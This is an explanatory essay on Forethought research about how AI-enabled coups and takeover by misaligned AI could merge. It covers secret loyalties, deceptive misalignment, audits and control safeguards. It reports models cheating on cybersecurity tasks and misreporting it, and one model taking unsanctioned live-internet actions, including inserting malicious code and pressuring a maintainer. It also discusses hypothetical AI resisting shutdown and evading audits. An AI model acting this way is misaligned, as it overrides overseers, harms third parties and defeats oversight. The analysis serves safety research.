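# Forethought researchers on how AI-enabled coups and takeover by misaligned AI could merge

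## Background: coups by people and takeover by AI

In an AI-enabled coup, advanced AI lets one person or a small group seize state power illegitimately. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for their own ends, against the will of the people responsible for controlling them. Until 2025, most research on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with takeover, while political scientists studied coups and had no reason to consider AI. The two dangers can also merge, because a person who stages a coup with AI may be relying on systems that later take power themselves.

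Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out that possibility in 2025. Davidson is a cofounder of Forethought, a research group that started in mid-2024, and Hadshar is a researcher there. The group is an Oxford nonprofit, funded by private donations, that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, according to Forethought's *About us*. Finnveden was a research analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, when he appeared on Forethought's podcast episode *Why make deals with misaligned AIs*. Davidson and Hadshar had both worked on takeover by misaligned AI first. Davidson wrote "The Danger of Runaway AI" for the Journal of Democracy in October 2023, and Hadshar published a review in April 2024 of the evidence that AI systems with the wrong goals might seek power.

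Two of their publications matter most here. Davidson posted the essay *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025) on the forum LessWrong on 10 January. A human takeover is one person or a small group using AI to gain control of a country or the world. The three then wrote Forethought's long report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which came out on 15 April. Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research for it while they worked at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder.

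### How ordinary coups work

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Forethought takes this count from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011). The paper counts only open attempts by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting head of state by unconstitutional means, and an attempt succeeds if they hold power for at least seven days. The count therefore leaves out power grabs by sitting leaders, such as a president who strips the courts of their power and stays in office, which are one of the two kinds of coup that matter for the argument about AI.

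Davidson describes military and executive coups in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. In a military coup, officers (usually senior ones, since they already have the authority) order units to occupy important buildings, intimidate anyone who might object, and announce over the radio that they are now in charge. In an executive coup, or self-coup (*autogolpe*), the plotter already heads the state. He fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to give himself more and more power, until the old legal order no longer exists.

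Davidson uses Venezuela to illustrate the slow kind of coup from beginning to end. It was a fairly healthy democracy in the middle of the twentieth century and stayed one for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. The change was contested, with no identifiable day on which the coup happened. At one stage, opponents jailed the head of state, who got out, won re-election and ended up an autocrat. Davidson thinks military coups in mature democracies are very rare, but he is much less confident that such countries can withstand executive coups. Forethought lists Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as relatively mature democracies where leaders have weakened the checks on their power.

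Either way, the plotter needs many other people. A president needs officials who will carry out his orders and supporters who will defend them, so he needs an ideology or justification they can rally behind, which limits how brazen he can be. He usually needs the army as well. According to the Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, presidents in Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, and Peru and Brazil in 2022 tried to widen their powers or stay in office longer, and failed after their militaries refused to help. Generals also need other people's cooperation after they take power. Davidson cites a junta in Ghana that governed so badly, and met so much discontent across society, that it handed power back to a more democratic government.

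It is less obvious why a general needs other soldiers' cooperation, since he can give orders. Davidson relies on the account in Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. The officers Singh interviewed in Ghana mostly told him that they had wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their men's, and that their politics had little to do with their choice. He also found that both sides avoid heavy fighting because they want to rule the country, not wreck it. Singh therefore rejected two older views, which Orbach describes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). One, which goes back to the strategist Edward Luttwak, treats a coup as a battle that the faster and more competent side wins. The other treats it as a violent election, in which officers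 back the side they agree with.

That makes a military coup a coordination game, where each person's best move depends on what he expects everyone else to do. Suppose most soldiers dislike the government but each expects the others to defend it. Each will then defend it too, because a lone rebel goes to prison, and so the expectation proves correct. If each soldier instead expects the others to accept the new junta, accepting it is the safe choice, and that expectation also proves correct. Both outcomes are stable, and either can occur without any change in the soldiers' private opinions. A plotter therefore has to make every soldier expect the others to accept the junta before they have time to confer.

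Much of the odd behaviour of coup plotters makes sense on this reading. They seize the radio station early, and Singh in effect advises them to use the broadcast to claim they have already won, rather than to argue that their cause is just. Davidson describes another tactic from the book, in which the plotter calls the top commanders into a room, tells them that they have all agreed to the coup, and waits. Some may have hinted at support and others may be appalled, but if nobody speaks up, each leaves thinking the others support it. Senior generals also have an advantage, because their rank brings connections they can use to shape what others believe.

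A minority can therefore win. Davidson imagines a plotter with a tenth of the army facing a majority that would rather keep the old government. If members of the majority do not know how many they are, and the radio is reporting that the coup has succeeded, they may well stand aside. Forethought cites more extreme real cases. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and in 1981, ten soldiers carried out the coup in Ghana. The stronger side can also lose for the same reason. In Orbach's retelling of Singh's case study, the plotters in Moscow in 1991 had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the country that the junta was old, isolated and losing its troops. The junta came to doubt that its own soldiers would obey, called off the attack on the parliament, and collapsed.

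Orbach accepts the core of this theory but objects that Singh's data start in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and that seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana. Orbach also thinks Singh was wrong to dismiss ideology and civilians. In the German plot of July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he lived, so the conspiracy collapsed when news spread that he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, a rebellion had real support among the generals, but it was doomed once the emperor, whom officers regarded as divine, ordered them to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels did take a television station and declare victory on air, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

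These are good objections to Singh's claim that beliefs and crowds don't matter. They weaken the coordination theory itself less, since in each case the ideology or the phone call seems to have worked by changing what soldiers and officers expected of one another. The argument about AI depends on a weaker claim that Singh and Orbach would both accept, which is that a plotter's force consists of people, who can hesitate or refuse. Davidson and his co-authors start from the point that this might stop being true once machines can do the work of soldiers and officials.

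### The argument for AI takeover

The argument that AI might seize power on its own account has a separate history. Its standard statements are Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives a compact version that draws on both, roughly as follows:

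1. AI keeps improving, and perhaps does so faster and faster, because AI tools help engineers to build better AI and because profits pay for more research.
2. AI systems come to outperform people in many domains. They may also outnumber people, and they run large parts of the economy and the armed forces.
3. Some of these systems are goal-driven, meaning that they select actions because those actions promote some goal. Developers might build them that way on purpose, since it is useful to be able to point an AI at a goal, or the trait might emerge in training.
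4. Power is useful for almost any goal. Bales uses the word broadly, for anything that helps many kinds of agent to pursue many kinds of objective, and money is the simplest example. Goal-driven systems will therefore tend to seek power, and since more of it usually helps more, they might not stop at a modest amount.
5. Nobody has solved the technical problem of making sure that an AI has desirable goals, so people cannot assume that its goals will rule out harming them.
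6. Given how capable and numerous the systems are, and how much people have already handed over to them, an attempt to seize power might succeed, at least if the systems can coordinate.

Bales thinks this argument is far from decisive. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some of the argument's steps and partly because he expects people to act on the risk. The three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on AI also disagree with each other. Yann LeCun has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously.

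Most of the objections Bales lists apply to the fifth step. Developers might have imperfect control over an AI's goals but enough to ensure a minimum of respect for humans. Training might give the system something like moral rules about means, so that it has ambitious goals but won't hurt people to achieve them. Or companies might decline to deploy systems that fail this test. Each of these objections could be right, but they all depend on developers either getting roughly the AI they intended or noticing that they haven't, and the field's vocabulary is largely about ways this can go wrong.

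An AI is *misaligned* if its goals differ from those its developers meant it to have. It need not be malicious; training may have given it slightly wrong goals. It is *deceptively misaligned* if it hides the difference by behaving as its developers want until it can act on its own goals. (Researchers also call this "deceptive alignment" or "scheming".) Deceptive misalignment is harder to detect because a deceptive AI would behave well in tests, as a well-aligned one would. *Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to accept correction, shutdown and limits on its power, and is separate from having good goals. An AI that cared about human welfare might resist shutdown because it believed it could do more good by staying on, while a corrigible AI with a badly chosen goal would still let people switch it off and try again.

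### Aligned to whom?

These definitions don't require developers to have good intentions. If the head of an AI company successfully trains a system to serve him personally, the system would still have the goals he intended if it helped him overthrow the government. Forethought points out that people who learn how to align AI could align it to one person or a few instead of to something broader, such as the good of society.

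Writers on AI takeover had noticed this possibility but mostly set it aside. Bales mentions that a group of humans might use AI to disempower everyone else and says this is worth thinking about, but then turns to his own topic. His broadest category of harm, disenfranchisement, is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. Rule by a single dictator would not count, because a human would still be making the decisions. So solving the alignment problem could prevent disenfranchisement in this sense and still leave nearly everyone without a say.

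When they announced their report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, put the two dangers side by side as three-step stories. Both begin with humanity developing superhuman AI. In the takeover story the AI is misaligned and power-seeking, and it seizes power for itself. In the coup story a small group controls the AI, and it seizes power for the group. Laid out like that, the stories look like alternatives. But whether somebody is trying to seize power and whether the AI is misaligned are separate questions, and the answer to both can be yes:

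| | The AI has the goals its developers meant it to have | The AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody is trying to seize power** | Neither danger | AI takeover, as in Bostrom and Carlsmith |
| **A person is trying to seize power** | AI-enabled coup with AI that stays obedient | AI-enabled coup with AI that has other goals |

The cells show which dangers are present, not what will happen, since plotters can fail and a misaligned AI may never get the chance to act. This report is about the bottom right cell, where a person uses AI to take over a state but is mistaken about the AI's goals. Forethought gives this case only a few sentences, saying that such a coup "might well temporarily succeed" until the AI systems seize power themselves. The same passage adds that a plotter is less likely to rely on AI that is obviously misaligned, so the concern is mainly AI that is deceptively misaligned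 and appears loyal.

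## January 2025: would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

In his January 2025 essay, Davidson tentatively leans towards the view that one person using AI to take over the world would be worse than AI taking over by itself. He expects AI to have better values than people on average, but neither an AI nor a person that seizes power would be average.

### Why AI might have better values than people

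Davidson argues that people fall well short of their own moral standards, whereas the AI systems of early 2025 were humble, open-minded, cooperative and kind. He attributes the difference to what each was rewarded for. Evolution favoured selfishness whenever individuals could get away with it. People also learn during their lives that selfishness often benefits them, although culture has become better at punishing it. An AI first learns from a huge body of human text, which contains plenty of selfishness and malice. Developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the AI's answers and training strengthens whatever produced the highly rated ones. They use this stage to reward kindness and honesty far more often than any human upbringing could.

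Developers can also watch an AI constantly while they train it, and perhaps inspect its thinking, which society cannot do to a person. Davidson admits that this gets harder once the AI is more capable than its supervisors, because they may reward it for tricking them into overrating its work. He suggests that "bootstrapping" might work, presumably by using systems developers already trust to oversee stronger ones.

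Davidson first wrote that AIs are only ever rewarded for "being" nice and helpful. In the edited version for Forethought's newsletter, he changed "being" to "appearing". This matters because a deceptively misaligned AI would appear nice too, so good conduct in training is weaker evidence about an AI's values than the first wording suggested.

An AI might still seek power. People often do, and a superhuman AI might find power very easy to get. Even the good values Davidson sees in current models, such as caring about human welfare, could give an AI reasons to want power.

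### Selecting for those who seize power

The comparison that matters is therefore between the AI that would actually seize power and the person who would, not between the average AI and the average person. Davidson thinks we know roughly how human values vary, since most people like happiness, games, love and friendship, even if some want awful things. His best guess is that a future AI's values would be better than a random person's, but he is far less certain about the AI's, and that uncertainty can reverse the comparison.

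Davidson made this point with a graph. Some invented numbers show how it works. Score values so that higher is better by human standards, and suppose that both distributions are normal and that only those who score below −1 seize power:

| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average before selection | 0 | 1 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1 | 3 |
| Share scoring below −1 | 16% | 25% |
| Average among those below −1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |

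The last row comes from a standard formula. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of everything below a cutoff c is μ − σφ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. AI starts a full point ahead and finishes more than a point behind. The wide spread is responsible: if AI values varied only as much as human values do, the same cutoff would leave an AI average of −1.4, slightly better than the human one. (For AI, "spread" mostly means our ignorance of what training will produce, not variation among AIs that already exist.)

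Davidson then says the cutoff in his graph is not quite the right way to think about the question. An agent that cares only about outcomes will want power whether the outcomes it cares about are good or bad. It is held back by a separate disposition to cooperate and to respect law, property and other people's freedom. In an AI, this could instead be corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown. An AI takeover would therefore mainly show that training for corrigibility had failed. It would probably also mean that training for good values had gone less well, but some obstacles might affect only corrigibility. Davidson mentions the view, associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that corrigibility is "unnatural" for a capable agent. A takeover would therefore greatly lower his estimate of the AI's corrigibility, but only moderately lower his estimate of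 how good its values were.

With the same invented numbers, this correction can change whether humans or AIs come out ahead. Suppose that 16% of humans and 25% of AIs still seize power, but because they score low on restraint, a separate trait whose correlation with good values is r. The average value score among those who seize power is then −1.53r for humans and 1 − 3.80r for AIs. If r = 1, restraint and good values are the same thing, and the results match the table. If r = 0.3, the averages are about −0.5 for humans and −0.1 for AIs, so AIs are ahead again. The order flips at about r = 0.44. Nobody knows the true correlation, and it may differ between humans and AIs.

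Davidson also doubts that AI values are as uncertain as the graph implies. He does not expect AI to care about things alien to us, because he thinks the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that humans and AI both pick up. An AI might chase reward or seek power, but he expects its goals to be recognisable and broadly good by human standards. He thinks people make too much of the objection that learning more about the world can overturn a whole set of values, because human values might shift for the same reason if humans stayed in control. A person a thousand years ago, for example, might have said that only God was good. Even after these corrections, he thinks selection makes AI takeover look worse than a comparison of averages would.

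### The person who seizes power

Human takeover also looks worse because of who would attempt it. Davidson expects anyone who seizes power for himself and a small group to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). In the example above, that would mean a higher correlation between low restraint and bad values among people. At r = 0.8, the human average falls to −1.2. However, people with such traits often treat others badly because they gain from it. A world ruler with advanced technology and material abundance would have less to gain, so he might behave better once his power was secure.

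Sadism and revenge are harder to excuse in this way, since a sadist wants the suffering itself. An AI with alien goals might waste the future on something worthless, but Davidson thinks it would be less likely than a human to hurt people out of cruelty. A future full of deliberate suffering could be worse than an empty one. He adds that some humans may not object to human extinction in itself, so human rule would not guarantee humanity's survival.

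He also gives a lot of weight to competence. A person in control of the world could make catastrophic mistakes with threats, binding commitments, or technologies that could destroy civilisation. An AI able to take over would have to be extremely smart and would probably avoid such mistakes, which he calls "a very big deal". But he concedes in his summary that a person who followed AI advice could do equally well. Someone who took over using AI would have access to such advice, so the AI would have an advantage only if the person ignored the advice or the advice was bad.

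### The training that might make AI worse

Davidson himself raises the most serious doubt in the essay. He bases his optimism on extrapolating from models that developers mainly trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. But internet text is running out, and he expects a very large share of future training to consist of tasks in automated environments, such as games, software engineering and AI research, where a program scores the result. Such scoring favours traits that make an AI productive. His examples include making progress minute by minute, avoiding anything not strictly necessary for the task, and disliking being behind schedule.

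An AI that took over with drives like these might use the future for something almost without value to humans. But Davidson expects such an AI to keep some concern for people from the rest of its training, and to create a lot of value even if it wasted large parts of the future. The mix of drives and concern would vary by industry, because AI for counselling or teaching would get far more training in kindness than AI for logistics. He suggests that developers could train a software engineering AI inside a virtual company, where it deals with colleagues and customers, and occasionally grade how it treated them as well as whether the code worked. He thinks this would make the AI less likely to seize power and more likely to create a good future if it did.

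His conclusion is that he is "honestly leaning towards" thinking AI takeover would be less bad.

### Replies on LessWrong

A commenter under Davidson's post said its arguments left him thinking the opposite, that human takeover would be better in expectation, though with significant uncertainty. He recalled that the question was a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, while he was there, and that various LessWrong users had concluded that human takeover was probably better. He also thought readers were treating the title's "might be worse" as "will be worse in expectation". The essay does lean towards the stronger claim.

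Another reply refined the comparison in a way that helps Davidson. Someone deciding whether to work on alignment should not compare the average world under AI control with the average world under human control, because extra work only changes the outcome in worlds where alignment nearly succeeds or nearly fails. An AI that narrowly escaped alignment is more likely to have kept some human values than a typical misaligned one. (What the comparison implies for priorities became a dispute of its own, including over the case where human takeover is only a tenth as bad.)

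Evan Hubinger, head of alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, replied that Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He thought it would be easy enough if developers stuck to training on text plus a little human feedback. But he expected them to use much more reinforcement learning based on outcomes, the kind OpenAI used for its o1 model, and thought this would make alignment much harder. Davidson answered that the difficulty of alignment affects how likely AI is to take over, and asked whether it also affects how bad a takeover would be, which was the subject of his post. Hubinger said it affects both, because it determines the values that lead an AI to seize power and how bad those values are.

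That seems right, and Davidson had raised a similar doubt himself about automated training. In the invented example, hard alignment would lower the AI's average before any selection took place, so the AI would lose its head start. It is unclear how likely this is. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that alignment could still prove as hard as the Apollo programme, on a scale with the steam engine at the easy end, and that the evidence so far has done little to rule this out. Another reader in the thread was more hopeful, arguing that developers can control an AI's values by controlling its data, even under heavy reinforcement learning, for instance by adding synthetic text about human values at the first stage of training.

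Another commenter disputed the claim that AI would not have alien values. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning routinely pick up goals their trainers did not intend, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. For example, one system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Someone pointed out in a reply under Davidson's post that this shows an AI may not care about what its trainers wanted, whereas Davidson's claim was that whatever it does care about will be something humans have a concept for, as they do for rulers. The critic accepted this. He still expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to put into human terms, but said he had only intuition to go on. Davidson's claim survives the exchange but is less reassuring, since a goal can be easy to understand and still leave no room for people.

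The critic also argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals might well cause extinction. A third participant replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and if he had been able to replace anyone on Earth, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The critic answered that a terrible human regime, unlike extinction, still leaves some chance of change for the better. This is a strong reason to prefer human takeover, but a ruler with superhuman AI could ask it how to make his power permanent. And anyone who thinks a life of severe suffering is worse than no life would not consider survival under a sadist better than extinction.

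A further objection challenges the inference on which Davidson's argument rests, from an AI's training to its values. If every AI capable of taking over would behave well in training, even a deceptively misaligned one, then that good behavior would be very little evidence of what the AI would do with power.

### How nice are current models?

One commenter doubted the comparison with humans because people often sound nicer than they act, and AI agents in similar positions might do the same. Others cited experiments, including one in which the early OpenAI model GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, compared with 37% for human participants. But a commenter under Davidson's post noted that the models had nothing at stake.

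By 2026 there was less favourable evidence from agents working towards real goals. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five models that it had set cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. All five tried to cheat, in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that, when questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. In a more serious case, the institute ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times and counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and made fake identities to pressure the maintainer,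 who refused. The institute knew of no real-world harm, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Its account, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted, left uncertain how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

Conduct like this is unlike that of the humble, cooperative AI Davidson described in early 2025. It looks less like malice than like an agent pursuing its task past every limit, which is what he feared from automated training. It is also evidence about restraint more than about values, and his own correction implies that an AI can have one without the other. One model's record is not a safe guide to another's, even within one company. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated least of the five models in the institute's July figures, but its Mythos 5 took nearly all the unsanctioned actions in the later case.

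## April 2025: the report on AI-enabled coups and the safeguards it shares with AI safety

Davidson assumed in his January essay that one person could seize power with AI. In the April report, Forethought argues that this could happen, even in an established democracy. The AI it has in mind would be far more capable than the systems of 2025 and would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, hacking and other skills useful for seizing power.

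Such AI would also be plentiful. Forethought starts from an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI got as much work out of each operation as a brain does, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) human-level workers, day and night. Forethought considers the higher end more plausible, partly because AI that does AI research would probably soon find ways to make better use of the same hardware.

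Leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are best placed to misuse this workforce. Forethought thinks the most plausible plotter at first wants much less power than a coup would give them.

### How AI could replace a plotter's supporters

Coup plotters normally need soldiers and officials, who can refuse. An AI workforce with *singular loyalty*, which openly obeys one leader above the law or the institution, would remove this check. Forethought does not expect singular loyalty by default, since there would be pressure to make AI follow the law, especially in the armed forces. But leaders benefit from loyal systems even if they are not planning a coup, and because leaders have real authority, it is hard to specify when an AI should disobey them. In one of the report's examples, a military hurriedly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without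 clear guidance on which comes first. The robots would then obey an illegal order in some situations.

*Secret loyalty* is harder to notice, because the AI appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else. Forethought uses the term for an AI that pursues its master's interests flexibly, as a human spy does, rather than one with only a backdoor, where a particular input triggers a particular bad behaviour. In 2025, building a secret loyalty into a major model would have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. Once AI does most of the research, a chief executive could have it make the next generation loyal to him with few people watching. That generation could make its successors loyal to him too, and eventually an army could be using them. Detection methods should also improve, but the company's AI might be much better than its auditors' AI.

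*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use far stronger AI capabilities than anyone else. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, or a government could merge them. Automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. Davidson put a 40% chance on software improvements alone delivering three years of progress (at recent rates) in the first four months after research is fully automated. Inside the leading company, executives could demand unrestricted use for themselves while other employees, no longer needed for the research, lost access. Forethought concedes that some trends point the other way. Four groups trained models near the frontier between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since.

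A hypothetical scenario shows how these developments reinforce each other. In 2030, Dr Nathan Reeves runs a single US government AI project and replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him. His private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and his AI workforce does this. Outsiders test the systems but don't find the secret loyalty, because no other organisation has comparable technology. The US military adopts the systems, and Reeves eventually uses them to make himself head of state.

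In this story, the AI adviser suggests the idea of secret loyalty. Reeves has replaced his researchers, so hardly anyone is left who could check whether the adviser is serving him, or whether the new systems are loyal to him rather than to the adviser. If the adviser were deceptively misaligned, Reeves might not see any difference until after the coup.

### The same steps for a different master

Forethought's three-step stories of AI takeover and AI-enabled coup differ only in whether the AI serves itself or a small group, so the report's more detailed routes to a coup mostly apply to AI takeover too. Forethought compares secret loyalty with deceptive misalignment in particular. In both, an AI hides its real aims, but a person plants the loyalty on purpose, while the misalignment arises by accident in training. Forethought suggests that researchers could make vague scenarios of AI takeover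 more concrete by working through coups first, since there is a large literature on how coups happen and on the weaknesses of particular institutions. It also suggests that if the evidence of misalignment is too weak to persuade anyone to slow AI development, the danger of a coup might be more convincing.

Forethought's argument holds whether or not people learn to align AI, since a plotter could use AI that is loyal to him or only appears to be, though he is less likely to rely on AI that is obviously misaligned. Successful alignment would therefore remove the danger of AI takeover but not of a coup. It might even make a coup more tempting, since the plotter could count on his AI. Research that lets developers give an AI whatever goals they like is as useful to a plotter as to anyone else.

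Research on detecting hidden goals looks more helpful against both dangers. It could reveal planted loyalties and make hidden misalignment obvious enough to deter plotters. But it would be less helpful if only a plotter had access to it. Forethought expects militaries to use AI that nobody trained for coups, so a plotter would not know in advance how it would respond to his orders. A reliable way to find out would make a coup much less risky for him.

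### Audits

The people most likely to plot a coup are also the ones in charge of the safeguards against it, and Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. But it argues that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone, because other powerful people would lose out. It also argues that many plotters would be opportunists. A leader might think of a coup only after an AI without restrictions had pointed out that it was the best way to get what he wanted. The second argument seems stronger in that it does not require a safeguard to survive a determined attack.

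In a later discussion of the report, Davidson said that most of its main safeguards also hinder misaligned AI. He began with the alignment audit, an investigation of whether a model has hidden goals. Forethought wants audits because someone could train a model to pass every ordinary test while keeping a secret loyalty.

The method comes from research on misalignment. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. As Forethought notes, the teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the training data and the model's internal workings, and ideally the training code and its history. It prefers independent auditors, but if a company refuses to give them full access, its own staff could do the deeper audit while outsiders did a more limited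 one.

Evidence from 2026 supports the demand for access. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could only interact with the models did not find the loyalty when they didn't know which politician the models had been trained to favour, and mostly failed even when they did know. Having another AI check the training data worked better, although it became less precise as the planted examples became rarer.

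These models were small, and their loyalty was much narrower than the kind Forethought fears. A broader loyalty would affect a model's behavior in more situations, which might make it easier to find, but a more capable model might also be better at hiding it.

Access to training data may also help more against coups than against AI takeover. A person who plants a loyalty probably has to put something in the data that an auditor could recognise, whereas a goal that arises by accident may come from data that looks harmless. The 2025 experiment does not settle this, because the researchers planted the model's hidden objective deliberately. To find accidental goals, auditors probably have to rely more on the model's internals and behaviour.

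Models' behaviour in tests is becoming harder to interpret. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though this does not mean that it behaved well because it suspected a test. If a model nearly always suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it would act when it felt sure that nobody was testing it. This weakens auditors' evidence whether they are looking for a planted loyalty or an accidental goal.

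Forethought also wants developers to monitor AI while people use it and to review the records afterwards, since signs of a plot might appear only over many sessions. Developers now commonly have one AI read another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make such monitoring possible while the institute tested unreleased models. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May.

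### Security against insiders

Security is meant to keep people from planting hidden goals in a model, which audits look for afterwards. Forethought considers senior executives the biggest threat, because they may already have the permissions they need or be able to demand them. It suggests requiring several people to approve access to models without restrictions, having several people review the code, and dividing development between teams. Developers could also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that anyone could later check whether somebody had altered the model.

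Davidson thinks that protecting a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from tampering reduces the risk of both AI-enabled coups and takeover by misaligned AI. An AI that works inside a company is in some ways another insider, and it may write much of the code and handle the weights itself. Requiring others to approve any change to a model would also restrict that AI, as long as the approvals come from people or from AI it does not control.

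Davidson puts particular emphasis on stopping hidden goals from passing to later models, which he says "could be pretty crucial". A misaligned AI that does AI research could give its successors its own goals, just as a secretly loyal one could pass on its loyalty, and it might manipulate people into helping. Forethought recommends training research AI to refuse any request to insert a secret loyalty, and keeping different human teams in charge of different stages of development even after AI could do all the work.

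Refusal is a weak defence against misaligned AI, because a deceptive system could refuse to help a human plotter and still corrupt its successor for its own purposes. Using separate human teams does not depend on the AI's honesty, but it would slow down a company that could otherwise automate everything. Forethought recognises that security measures can reduce productivity and wants research into measures that reduce it less, which leaders would have less excuse to drop.

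### Rules for governments and armies

Under the report's rules, developers would train AI to follow the law and refuse to take part in coups, and government AI would not serve partisan interests. Other rules apply to the people and institutions around the AI. No one person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, so different officers should command them, or orders to large groups of them should need several people's approval. A military should also get its AI from several independent developers, so that compromising one supplier would not give someone control of the whole force. Forethought adds that autonomous weapons should have a remote off switch that does not depend on the AI having learned to obey it.

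According to Davidson, clear rules for government and military AI make it harder for both people and misaligned AI to use these systems to seize power. This argument is more convincing for rules about institutions than for rules about how the AI should behave. A deceptively misaligned AI would appear to follow its rules and might break them when they mattered. A hard-wired off switch or a second supplier could still limit the damage, but having several suppliers would help less if all their models had the same flaw, or if misaligned systems from different companies cooperated.

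Forethought also puts a lot of hope in contracts, since a government cannot change a company's terms of service by itself, although it can pressure the company. According to Transformer's commentary *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the Trump administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year by mid-2026, after the company tried to insist on safeguards for the military use of its Claude models. The government had also claimed that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. A company may suffer serious consequences for defending its contracts, though the dispute does not show that contracts are useless.

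### Transparency

Forethought wants AI projects to disclose what their models can do, including models that only their own staff use. Projects should also disclose who uses the models, for what, and with how much computing power. If publishing this information would be dangerous, projects should still share it with many of their employees, the executive branch, legislators from all the major parties, and independent auditors. Whistleblowers would need protection, and the AI itself should alert outsiders if somebody asks for help with a coup.

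Davidson thinks transparency reduces both risks, but he is less certain of this than he is about audits or security. Someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might worry that transparency would stop the company from saving the world. Davidson thinks no company or project deserves such trust. The disagreement may be less about transparency than about whether anyone can safely be given a large, secret lead, and someone plotting a coup would have every reason to claim to be that person.

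### A single project

The two concerns conflict most over whether a government should merge the leading AI developers into one project. Davidson guesses a merger would raise the risk of human takeover and lower the risk from misaligned AI. He therefore thinks people who worry about coups should be careful about opposing a merger, and people who worry about AI takeover should be careful about pushing for one.

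The case for merging is that rivals would no longer need to cut corners to keep up with each other. A single project could spend more on safety and better protect its models from foreign spies and from AI systems that might try to copy themselves elsewhere. But it would also give its leaders nearly exclusive access to its models. Nobody outside the project would understand its methods well enough to audit it, and its own audits would be unreliable because the AI running them might have secret loyalties. Without rival developers of similar ability, the project would also have no independent AI to monitor its systems.

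Most of these arguments against a single project also apply to misaligned AI. If the project's models were deceptively misaligned, nobody else could notice, and every system the government and army used would have the same flaw. A merger therefore reduces misalignment risk only if the benefit of ending the domestic race outweighs the loss of outside checks. Davidson's guess that it would is reasonable, but whether he is right depends on how much safety work the project does with the time it gains, and foreign competition might leave it little time.

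Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless other risks make it necessary. If it happens, courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries should oversee the centralised project. Several companies should be allowed to sell access to its models, and no official should be able to take the biggest decisions alone.

The United States still had competing AI developers in 2026, but the federal government was gaining influence over who could use their best models first. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order directing national security agencies to build a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the agencies also had to design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was covered. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s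 New De Facto AI...* that the government would get access up to 30 days before release.

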